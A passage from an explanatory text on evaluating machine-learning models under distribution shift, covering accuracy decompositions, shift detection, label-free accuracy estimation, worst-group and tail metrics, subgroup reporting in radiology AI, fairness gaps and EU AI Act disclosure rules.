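2. Train a second classifier to tell which setting an input came from. Let π(*x*) be the probability it gives to the new setting.
3. If the two samples are the same size, weight each old input by π(*x*) and each new one by 1 − π(*x*). (Unequal samples need a correction.)
4. Calculate the weighted error rate for each sample. These are the two averages over S, and subtraction gives the three parts.

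A photographed invoice gets a weight of zero because the second classifier can identify it as new with certainty. Inputs that are hard to classify as old or new have the most influence.

### From West Virginia to Maryland

Cai and colleagues trained a model on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the data, knowing that it affects employment and that people in Maryland tend to have more of it.

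| Part of the fall | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More hard inputs | 0.8 points | 0.7 |
| Changed relation | 6.3 points | 1.0 |
| New or rare inputs | 1.4 points | 0.7 |

Accuracy fell mostly because people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states, which suggests that the records lacked something important. When the team added education and retrained the model on data from West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This was presumably cheaper than a large new survey in Maryland.

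The team already knew what was missing, though. An outside analyst using the method would have learned to look for a missing feature or collect new data, but not which feature was missing. The result also depends on what the records contain. Once education is included, the difference in education between the states counts as a change in the inputs.

In another test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. New or rare inputs accounted for 17.2 points of the fall in accuracy, and the other two parts were close to zero. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young people, new or rare inputs accounted for 5.2 points, and the first two parts for 2.0 and 0.3. Giving the older people more weight then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, with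 no new data. A large loss from new or rare inputs is therefore not enough to show that a developer has to collect more examples.

The method can also reveal a change that the total does not show. Cai and colleagues examined a network trained to make old and new satellite images indistinguishable in its internal features. It and an ordinary network both lost about 7 points on newer images. For the ordinary network, the whole loss came from changes in the features. The special training reduced that part to under 2 points, but a changed relation between features and answers now accounted for 5.3 points. The training had made the features similar for old and new images, but not equally informative about both.

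The calculation needs some overlap between the settings and works only for averages, so it can't explain a fall in worst-group accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis by looking for subgroups with a large fall in performance. An expert first sets the minimum subgroup size and the smallest fall worth reporting.

### Tests for a change in the inputs

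New inputs usually arrive without correct answers, but a developer can still use a two-sample test to check whether the new inputs differ from the old ones. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on small images of digits and objects. Testing thousands of pixels directly works poorly, so they first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The most effective list was the image classifier's own output, meaning its probability for each of the ten classes. For each class, they then measured the largest gap between the old and new images:

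$$Z = \max_z \left| F_P(z) - F_Q(z) \right|$$

$F_P(z)$ is the share of old images to which the classifier gives a probability of at most $z$ for a given class, and $F_Q(z)$ is the same share for new images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest absolute difference between $F_P(z)$ and $F_Q(z)$ over all values of $z$. A Bonferroni correction accounts for running ten tests.

This approach detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. But some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The tests detected a clear difference, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of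 handwritten digits, although researchers had long treated that split as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was far too large to be chance, but it didn't affect accuracy.

A harmful shift can also escape detection. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the best method detected the shift in 25% of cases with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A change that makes a model fail on a tenth of its inputs can lower accuracy by almost 10 points. If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, as with the pharmacy's Sunday hours, no test on inputs can detect the change, no matter how many inputs it uses.

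The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its harm. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes three tasks on business records with the same average Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, 0.86. Accuracy changed by 13 points in one task, 63 in another, and 9 in the opposite direction in the third.

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a detected shift is harmful. A classifier picks out the inputs that look most typical of the new data, people label them, and the developer measures the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, a few labels were enough to separate harmful from harmless shifts. But the check focuses on the most unusual inputs, so it may exaggerate the damage when most inputs haven't changed.

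Newer work tries to test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the error has risen too far above its original level, so a change in the inputs alone does not justify an alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which covers models for tables of data, compares harmful and harmless shifts of the same size. Its detector mostly raised no alarm on harmless shifts, but it did raise false alarms on a minority of the datasets. According to the paper, this is the realistic limit for a monitor of this type that has no correct answers to check against.

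### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods go further and estimate the new accuracy itself. Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Run the model on labelled inputs from the old setting that it did not train on, and measure its accuracy.
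2. Choose a confidence threshold *t* so that the share of these inputs above it equals that accuracy.
3. Run the model on unlabelled inputs from the new setting, and report the share above *t* as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 labelled inputs right, and its confidence is above 0.70 on 80 of the 100. The threshold is then 0.70. If its confidence is above that threshold on 60 of 100 new inputs, its estimated accuracy on them is 60%.

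The method doesn't require every confident answer to be right, because confident errors can cancel out against correct answers below the threshold. The estimate is wrong by exactly the difference between the two:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = \Pr(\text{confident and wrong}) - \Pr(\text{unsure and right})$$

On the old data this difference is zero, because step 2 makes it so. On the new data it may not be:

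| | Old data | New data, errors balanced | New data, many confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 72 | 54 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| Unsure and right | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Unsure and wrong | 12 | 34 | 34 |
| Estimated accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 60% | 36% |

The last two columns look identical to anyone without the correct answers. The waterbird classifier described earlier could easily produce the last column. If it confidently labels waterbirds on land as land birds, ATC will count those errors as correct.

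Garg and colleagues found that ATC worked well when the new images showed kinds of object seen in training. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, the accuracy estimates from a variant that uses the probabilities of all the classes were off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for simply averaging the model's confidence. It did worse when the images showed kinds of animal or object absent from training, even within known categories. The average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points on one set of living things, and from 10.3 to 18.3 on one set of non-living things.

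They also proved that ATC is accurate on a simple kind of artificial data, in which one feature always indicates the right answer and another is only spuriously correlated with it. The estimate stays correct as the spurious correlation weakens. But if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values, so that its strongest signals disappear, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Predicting accuracy on 29 datasets

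*ODP-Bench* compares ten methods for predicting accuracy without correct answers, including ATC, on 29 shifted datasets. It uses each method to score 1,444 trained models, then calculates the rank correlation between the scores and the models' true accuracies. It calls a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

The next table gives some of the results. The COT method compares the model's answers on the new data with the correct answers on the old data.

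| Dataset | New data | ATC | COT | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificially damaged pictures | 0.95 | 0.98 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Different backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.84 | 9 of 10 |
| PACS | Different artistic styles | 0.71 | 0.50 | 5 of 10 |
| Terra Incognita | Different wildlife cameras | 0.37 | −0.12 | 0 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.96 | 1 of 10 |
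| CelebA | Blond men | 0.39 | −0.92 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | 1 of 10 |

ATC fails on the last three datasets because models make confident errors on their test sets. Each test set is a group for which a spurious correlation in the training data does not hold. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and models confidently label blond men as not blond.

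On Waterbirds, COT ranks the models almost exactly backwards, so someone who followed it would probably choose one of the worst. This is worse than failing to distinguish good models from bad ones. If COT always ranked models backwards, a user could reverse its ranking. But its ranking is almost perfect on damaged pictures, so a user would have to know what kind of shift had occurred before knowing whether to reverse it.

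Predicted accuracies can be wrong even if their correlation with the true accuracies is 1. If three models are right 60%, 50% and 40% of the time and a method predicts 95%, 90% and 85%, it ranks them correctly but overestimates their accuracy by 35 to 45 points. The benchmark's results are therefore more useful for choosing among models than for deciding whether one is still good enough to use.

### Why inputs alone don't determine accuracy

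Better methods can't remove this problem entirely. Garg and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, no method can work in every case, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs. If two shifts produce the same new inputs but different correct answers, a method has the same information in both cases and must give the same estimate.

Suppose an email filter marks every message with a link as spam:

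| Old messages | With a link | Without a link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The filter gets 300 + 450 = 750 of the 1,000 messages right, or 75%. Later, half of all messages contain a link, up from 35%. How accurate is the filter now?

Under covariate shift, 86% of messages with a link (300/350) are still spam, and 69% of messages without a link are still ordinary. The filter's new accuracy is then 0.5 × 86% + 0.5 × 69%, or about 77%.

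Under label shift, 60% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail still contain links, so spam would have to make up 80% of messages for half of all messages to contain a link. The filter catches 60% of spam and correctly passes 90% of ordinary mail, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%.

The same observation therefore implies a small improvement or a fall of 9 points, depending on the assumption. If the relation can change in any way, the accuracy could be anything. For example, if spammers had stopped using links and every ordinary message now had one, the filter would be wrong every time.

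*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without correct answers commonly assume that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. This is reasonable when a camera lens gets dirty, since the objects in front of it have not changed, but the assumption often fails. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which changes in this relation were the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples.

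### Testing where the system will be used

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article in *PLOS Biology*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) conclude that until better general tests exist, the only true way to evaluate a model for a particular use is to test it on data from that use. They argue that test images of something like wildlife can't cover every distance, angle, background and species that a camera will record. In one of their examples, researchers trained a network on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% on data like its training images but as low as 36% on other collections from the same region.

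That is the worst figure they give for one network from 2020, so it doesn't show how large the fall usually is. Tests elsewhere can still help a buyer make a shortlist, particularly where accuracy on the line holds. But the email example supports their main point, since only correct answers from the new setting could show which accuracy was right.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The article adds that good results at one outside hospital don't guarantee good results at another.

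O'Shea-Wheller and Murray suggest that researchers link their papers to online tools that let readers run a model on their own images. Readers then don't have to install the model, but they still have to supply the correct answers. If a model's accuracy is about 85%, measuring it to within 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 200 randomly chosen inputs, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,200. At three minutes per X-ray, a radiologist would need 10 hours for the smaller set or 60 for the larger, reading each image once.

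The cost also recurs, because last year's labels can't be used to measure this year's accuracy. Garg and colleagues call fresh labels prohibitively expensive, especially where the data keeps changing. A hospital can save some of the work by using a shift test to decide when to label a larger sample. It still needs to label a few random cases regularly, because a shift test can't detect a change if only the right answers change.

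## Reporting the worst and rarest cases

A developer who has paid for fresh correct answers can use them to calculate measures besides the overall percentage. These measures give more weight to small groups or large errors, which also makes them more sensitive to chance.

### Alternatives to a single average

Suppose a program forwards customers' emails to the right department, and its developer tests it on 1,000 recent ones:

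| Language | Emails | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 700 | 665 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Spanish | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Polish | 80 | 68 | 85% | 76% to 91% |
| Welsh | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

The program gets 931 emails right, so its overall accuracy is 93.1%.

The simplest alternative is to publish the table itself so that readers can apply their own weights. A company whose customers write half in English and half in Polish can work out that it should expect about 90%. But someone has to record the language of every email, and a table with hundreds of rows is hard to read. A table also doesn't rank two programs when each is better on some groups.

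The unweighted mean of the four accuracies is (95 + 90 + 85 + 90) / 4 = 90%, which is the accuracy the developer would see if the four languages were equally common. It raises the weight of the Welsh emails from 2% to 25%, so one more error among them lowers the unweighted mean by 1.25 points but the overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The unweighted mean suits a developer who thinks every language deserves equal attention or who doesn't know the future mix of languages.

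The worst-group accuracy is 85%, for Polish. Accuracy on English emails could fall from 95% to 86% without changing that figure. A developer who judges programs by worst-group accuracy alone therefore treats a small gain for the worst group as worth almost any loss elsewhere, as long as no other group falls below it.

The average loss over the worst fraction of inputs, or tail loss, requires no groups. The loss for each output might be the number of minutes by which a program misjudges a delivery time. To calculate the tail loss, sort the *n* losses from largest to smallest and average the first fraction α of them:

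$$\text{tail loss} = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_{(i)}$$

Suppose ten delivery estimates are off by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 14 and 25 minutes. The average error is 6 minutes, but the average over the worst fifth is 19.5 minutes. No group of two or more of these deliveries can have a higher average error, even a group nobody thought to check.

The tail loss adds information to the error rate only if some errors are larger than others. If each email is scored only as right or wrong, the worst tenth consists of the 69 emails the program got wrong and 31 it got right, so the tail loss is 69%. Any group making up a tenth of the emails therefore has an accuracy of at least 31%, but the formula for the lowest possible group accuracy already gives that figure. The tail can also fill with examples whose answer keys are wrong, because a program that confidently gives the right answer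 to them gets a large loss.

### Worst-group accuracy in WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts and chose a measure to suit each one. The table gives four of their results for models with ordinary training:

| Task | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic online comments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 92.2% on average |
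| Predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of users | 53.8% | 71.9% on average |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs from new countries | Unweighted mean over photography sessions | 49.6% | 63.3% if the training data included those countries |
| Identifying land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% if the training data included later images |

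In the comments dataset, each group is either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. The two are kept separate because a model that labels every mention of an identity as toxic would be right about the toxic comments, which would partly hide its errors on the non-toxic ones. Since one comment can mention two identities, the groups overlap and the formula for overall accuracy doesn't apply, but the lowest group accuracy is still easy to find.

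The Amazon measure is less extreme than the minimum. Accuracy is at least 53.8% for about nine users in ten. With so many users, the lowest score would probably belong to someone with a few odd reviews.

A low score for one group doesn't by itself show that it was neglected in training, because the group may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which is harder to detect where it grows densely. A model trained only on images from such a region might still do worse there. For the satellite images, adding later images to the training data raised accuracy in the worst region by 16 points, so the region's difficulty can't account for that part of the errors.

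They had no such comparison for the comments, but they did try a training method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. It raised the worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, so at least 14 points of the 36-point gap were avoidable. The method didn't improve the results on the other datasets. Koh and colleagues also mention training for the worst case over all groups of a given size, which is closely related to the tail loss and can protect groups without labels.

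These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The benchmark is still a good example of matching the measure to the use. For wildlife photographs, it uses a measure that gives more weight to rare species, because conservationists most need accurate counts of those.

### Small groups and chance

The program's accuracy is 90% on both Spanish and Welsh emails, but the Welsh figure rests on only 20 of them. The usual margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a range of 77% to 103% for 18 correct out of 20, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval avoids this:

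$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the Welsh emails, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. Polish has the lowest observed accuracy, but the program's true accuracy may well be lowest on Welsh.

Picking the lowest of several results makes the problem worse, as it does in a search for failing groups. If a system is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups and the developer runs 50 tests on each, the lowest score will average about 81.5%. With five groups, it would average about 85%. A company can therefore lower its reported worst-group accuracy simply by reporting on more groups, even if the system is equally accurate on all of them. Running more tests per group reduces the effect. With 500 tests on each of 20 groups,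 the lowest score would average between 87% and 88%.

An interval calculated for the worst group alone doesn't account for this selection, so the developer needs to correct for the number of groups or run a second test on new inputs, as in a search.

Rare failures require even more tests. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate has a probability of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of passing them all. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests make 300 tests, but they aren't independent, and an agent that can handle those ten requests may pass nearly all of them. The Princeton team kept safety violations out of its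 average for a different reason, but a separate safety score can't make up for too few tests either.

### Testing more of the rare inputs

A developer can get more precise figures for small groups by testing more inputs from those groups, which statisticians call oversampling. Suppose the developer of the email program collects 200 emails in each language, 800 in all, and gets the same four accuracies. The Welsh result is now 180 correct out of 200, and its interval narrows from 70–97% to 85–93%.

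The plain share of correct outputs is no longer a useful estimate of overall accuracy. The program gets 720 of the 800 emails right, or 90%, but this applies to an inbox in which a quarter of the messages are in Welsh. To recover the figure for the real inbox, the developer weights each group's accuracy by its real share:

$$0.70 \times 95\% + 0.20 \times 90\% + 0.08 \times 85\% + 0.02 \times 90\% = 93.1\%$$

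The margin of error on the overall figure grows from about 1.6 points to about 2.3, partly because the new test uses fewer emails and partly because English emails carry most of the weight but make up only a quarter of the test. This is usually a good trade for a developer who already knows the overall accuracy well and needs to learn about the smaller groups.

The method works only if the developer chooses emails at random within each language and knows each language's real share of emails from another source. If the extra Welsh emails all come from a folder of complaints, reweighting corrects the share of Welsh emails, but complaints are still overrepresented among them.

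### Choosing a model from two examples per group

Developers also use group results to choose among models, and results from a very small group can lead them to choose the wrong one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested this with deliberately scarce data. Most of the experiments used 800 training images and 200 validation images, arranged so that a misleading feature nearly always matched the right answer. For example, nearly all smiling faces had a bold watermark and nearly all others had a faint one. Each group that broke the pattern had eight training images and two validation images.

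They then applied several methods for correcting the models, and for most of these they chose the version with the highest unweighted mean accuracy across the four groups on the validation images. In a group with two images, one image changes the group's accuracy by 50 points, which changes the mean by 12.5 points and the worst-group accuracy by up to 50.

A model for detecting tumours in tissue images shows how misleading such a small sample can be. Before any correction, it classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly. The published figures imply that one small group contained only two images, both misclassified, and that the model got both images in the other small group right. Its average group accuracy was therefore 75%. On 6,800 test images, split equally among the groups, its average group accuracy was 55.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%.

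In another experiment, the models had to recognise blond hair, and the small group was blond men. The researchers removed the misleading feature, here a person's gender, at a chosen layer of the network. A correction near the first layer worked best on the validation images, but one at the sixth worked best on the test images. The model chosen using the validation images had an average group accuracy of 77.1%, less than a percentage point above the uncorrected model's 76.2%.

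Wrong group labels made it even harder to choose a version. For the watermark task, the researchers also tried software that infers the groups from how a network makes its decisions. It put 30 images in one of the small groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the researchers applied another correction method with these labels, the version they selected reached 57.0% on the test images, compared with 68.7% when they used the true labels. Another of their top 20 versions would have done about as well as the one chosen with the true labels, but the validation score didn't identify it.

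The researchers made minority groups this small on purpose, to imitate fields such as medicine where data is limited. They tested only one network design and only tasks with two possible answers. Their result doesn't show that choosing by group accuracy fails when each group has hundreds of images. But even on the Follicles dataset, which they left unaltered, four of the five correction methods have the same worst-group accuracy, 66.7%. The smallest group probably has only about a dozen test images, too few to tell the methods apart.

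### What studies of radiology software report

Buyers of medical AI often can't look up its results for particular patient groups. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial radiology software on patients, covering 252 products from 142 manufacturers. They checked whether each study reported the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, and whether it reported the software's performance for those groups.

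| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients in at least one kind of group | 392 | 72% |
| Performance by group | 83 | 15% |
| Both, for the same groups | 77 | 14% |

Six studies gave group results without the number of patients in each group, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for them. Race and ethnicity had the least coverage, with only eight studies giving both patient numbers and results.

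Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report group results. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the 95% interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. There was also no significant link between reporting and funding from the manufacturer, but the interval for that estimate was wide enough to include funding halving the odds or nearly doubling them.

To show why the missing results matter, Walston and colleagues used the same lower bound that applies to any group in an average. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, meaning that it found 84% of the patients with the condition, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. The team calculates that the product's sensitivity for women could be as low as

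$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.84}{0.47} \approx 66\%$$

This is a worst case, and the team doesn't claim that the product performs badly for women. The calculation should use women's share of the patients with the condition, because sensitivity is measured only in those patients. If women made up 30% of them, the lower bound would be about 47%.

Sample size for sensitivity likewise depends on the number of people who are ill. The team calculated that measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points takes 139 patients with the disease in each group. One tuberculosis study included 553 men and 679 women, of whom about 10% had the disease. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,400 of each. The team estimated that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets with enough information were probably too small to compare men and women. One of the 14 had 5,887 patients, but only 0.3% of them, fewer than 20 people,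 had tuberculosis. Another dataset with less than half as many patients was large enough because 30% of them were ill.

The review counts published papers, so manufacturers may have unpublished group results. One person designed and carried out the review, and the team acknowledges that this may have affected which studies it includes.

Official product documents in Japan contain even less. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the documents for radiology products approved there and found that none gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Documents for only three products (15%) gave performance by make of scanner. For one, which detects lung nodules, sensitivity ranged from 65% on GE machines to 69% on Canon machines, and false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 across manufacturers. A hospital could use those figures directly because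 it knows which scanner it owns.

### Who draws the groups

Worst-group accuracy depends on the list of groups, which is often written by the developer of the product being tested. If the developer of the email program combines Spanish and Polish into "other European languages", the program is correct on 248 of that group's 280 emails, or 88.6%. The worst-group accuracy rises from 85% to 88.6%, although the program hasn't changed. Splitting the Polish emails by region instead would probably lower the worst-group accuracy.

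Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that such choices affect the conclusions people can draw, and that evaluators should document each choice and the reason for it. Readers can then at least see that the evaluators merged two languages. Evaluators can also settle the list of groups before they see any results, so that they can't choose the most flattering grouping afterwards. Neither precaution helps with a group that nobody thought to include, although the search methods described earlier may find it.

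Wrong labels in the test data can also determine which group comes out worst. If 10% of the labels for one group are wrong in a task with two possible answers, a perfect system will score 90% on that group. A developer who trains the system to score higher than that is teaching it to reproduce the errors. This is a realistic concern in medicine. The bone and joint X-rays described earlier, for example, had incomplete labels. Developers should therefore check the labels in the worst group before retraining the system.

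Even with perfect labels and plenty of data, ranking systems by worst-group accuracy alone can favour an odd choice. A system with 60% accuracy on all four groups would rank above one with 59% on the worst group and 95% on the other three. Few people would choose the first system, even if they cared most about the worst-off group. Reporting every group's accuracy alongside the minimum lets them see how much the other groups would lose.

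### Whether unequal accuracy is unfair

A gap in results between groups, which people often take as evidence that a system is unfair, can appear even when a model predicts as well as possible for every group. A model with equal results may still serve one group badly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show both in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

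Suppose a program predicts from a scan alone whether a patient has a disease. In both group A and group B, 5% of patients with clear scans and 60% of those with cloudy scans have the disease. The most accurate program predicts disease for every cloudy scan and no disease for every clear one. It is right for 95% of patients with clear scans and 60% of those with cloudy ones.

| | Clear scans | Cloudy scans | Accuracy |
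|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 91.5% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |

The program is 14 points less accurate for group B because more patients in that group have scans that are hard to interpret. No program using only these scans could do better for either group. A program that was 77.5% accurate for both groups would look fair in a table, but it would make avoidable errors on group A.

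To test for this explanation, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's accuracy with the accuracy on the whole population after reweighting it to have the same mix of inputs:

$$T_B = \text{accuracy on group B} - \sum_{v} \Pr(v \mid \text{group B}) \times \text{accuracy on all inputs of type } v$$

In the example, the second term is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, so $T_B$ is zero and the mix of scans explains the gap. If the program did worse on group B's cloudy scans than on group A's, $T_B$ would be negative. The researchers can also reweight by the right answers or by the model's own risk scores, depending on what they think differs between the groups.

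They tried this on US census data, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. In one task, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and differences in the recorded features explained much of the variation in performance. In another, it predicted whether a person had public health insurance, and the recorded features generally didn't explain the gaps. Adding each person's group as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. The relation between features and insurance therefore seems to differ between groups, so a developer has reason to collect more information or include the group in the model.

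A $T_B$ of zero doesn't show that a gap is unavoidable. A bad program that gets 70% of clear scans and 55% of cloudy ones right in both groups will also have a $T_B$ of zero, since its errors depend only on the scan. The test can't show whether a better program would have narrowed the gap. Pfohl and colleagues say this, and recommend using the test in addition to the table of group results.

Biased data is a harder problem. Suppose doctors order scans for most patients in group A but only for the sickest in group B. The program may predict well for everyone in the hospital's records and badly for the people in group B who never got a scan. Pfohl and colleagues show that when both the group and the outcome affect who enters the data, even the best possible model for the recorded patients may be wrong for the wider population. Nobody can detect this from the records alone without knowing or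 assuming how patients entered them.

A gap that passes the test can still matter. In the scan example, patients in group B get a wrong prediction 22.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% in group A, and explaining the gap statistically doesn't help them. The hospital could offer a follow-up test to everyone with a cloudy scan, which would help group B most. Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness depends on how people use a model and what happens to patients as a result, so accuracy figures alone can't show whether a model is fair.

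### The EU disclosure rules

The EU AI Act requires some of this information for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, the provider must state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article also requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, to perform consistently throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

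Under Article 13, those instructions, which go to the organisations that use the system, must include the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. The instructions must also describe the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used, but only "when appropriate".

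Neither article specifies a minimum accuracy, the groups to report or the number of tests each group needs. The 18 correct Welsh emails out of 20 could appear in the instructions as "90%", with no interval. A buyer who wants group sizes and intervals may therefore have to ask for them.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
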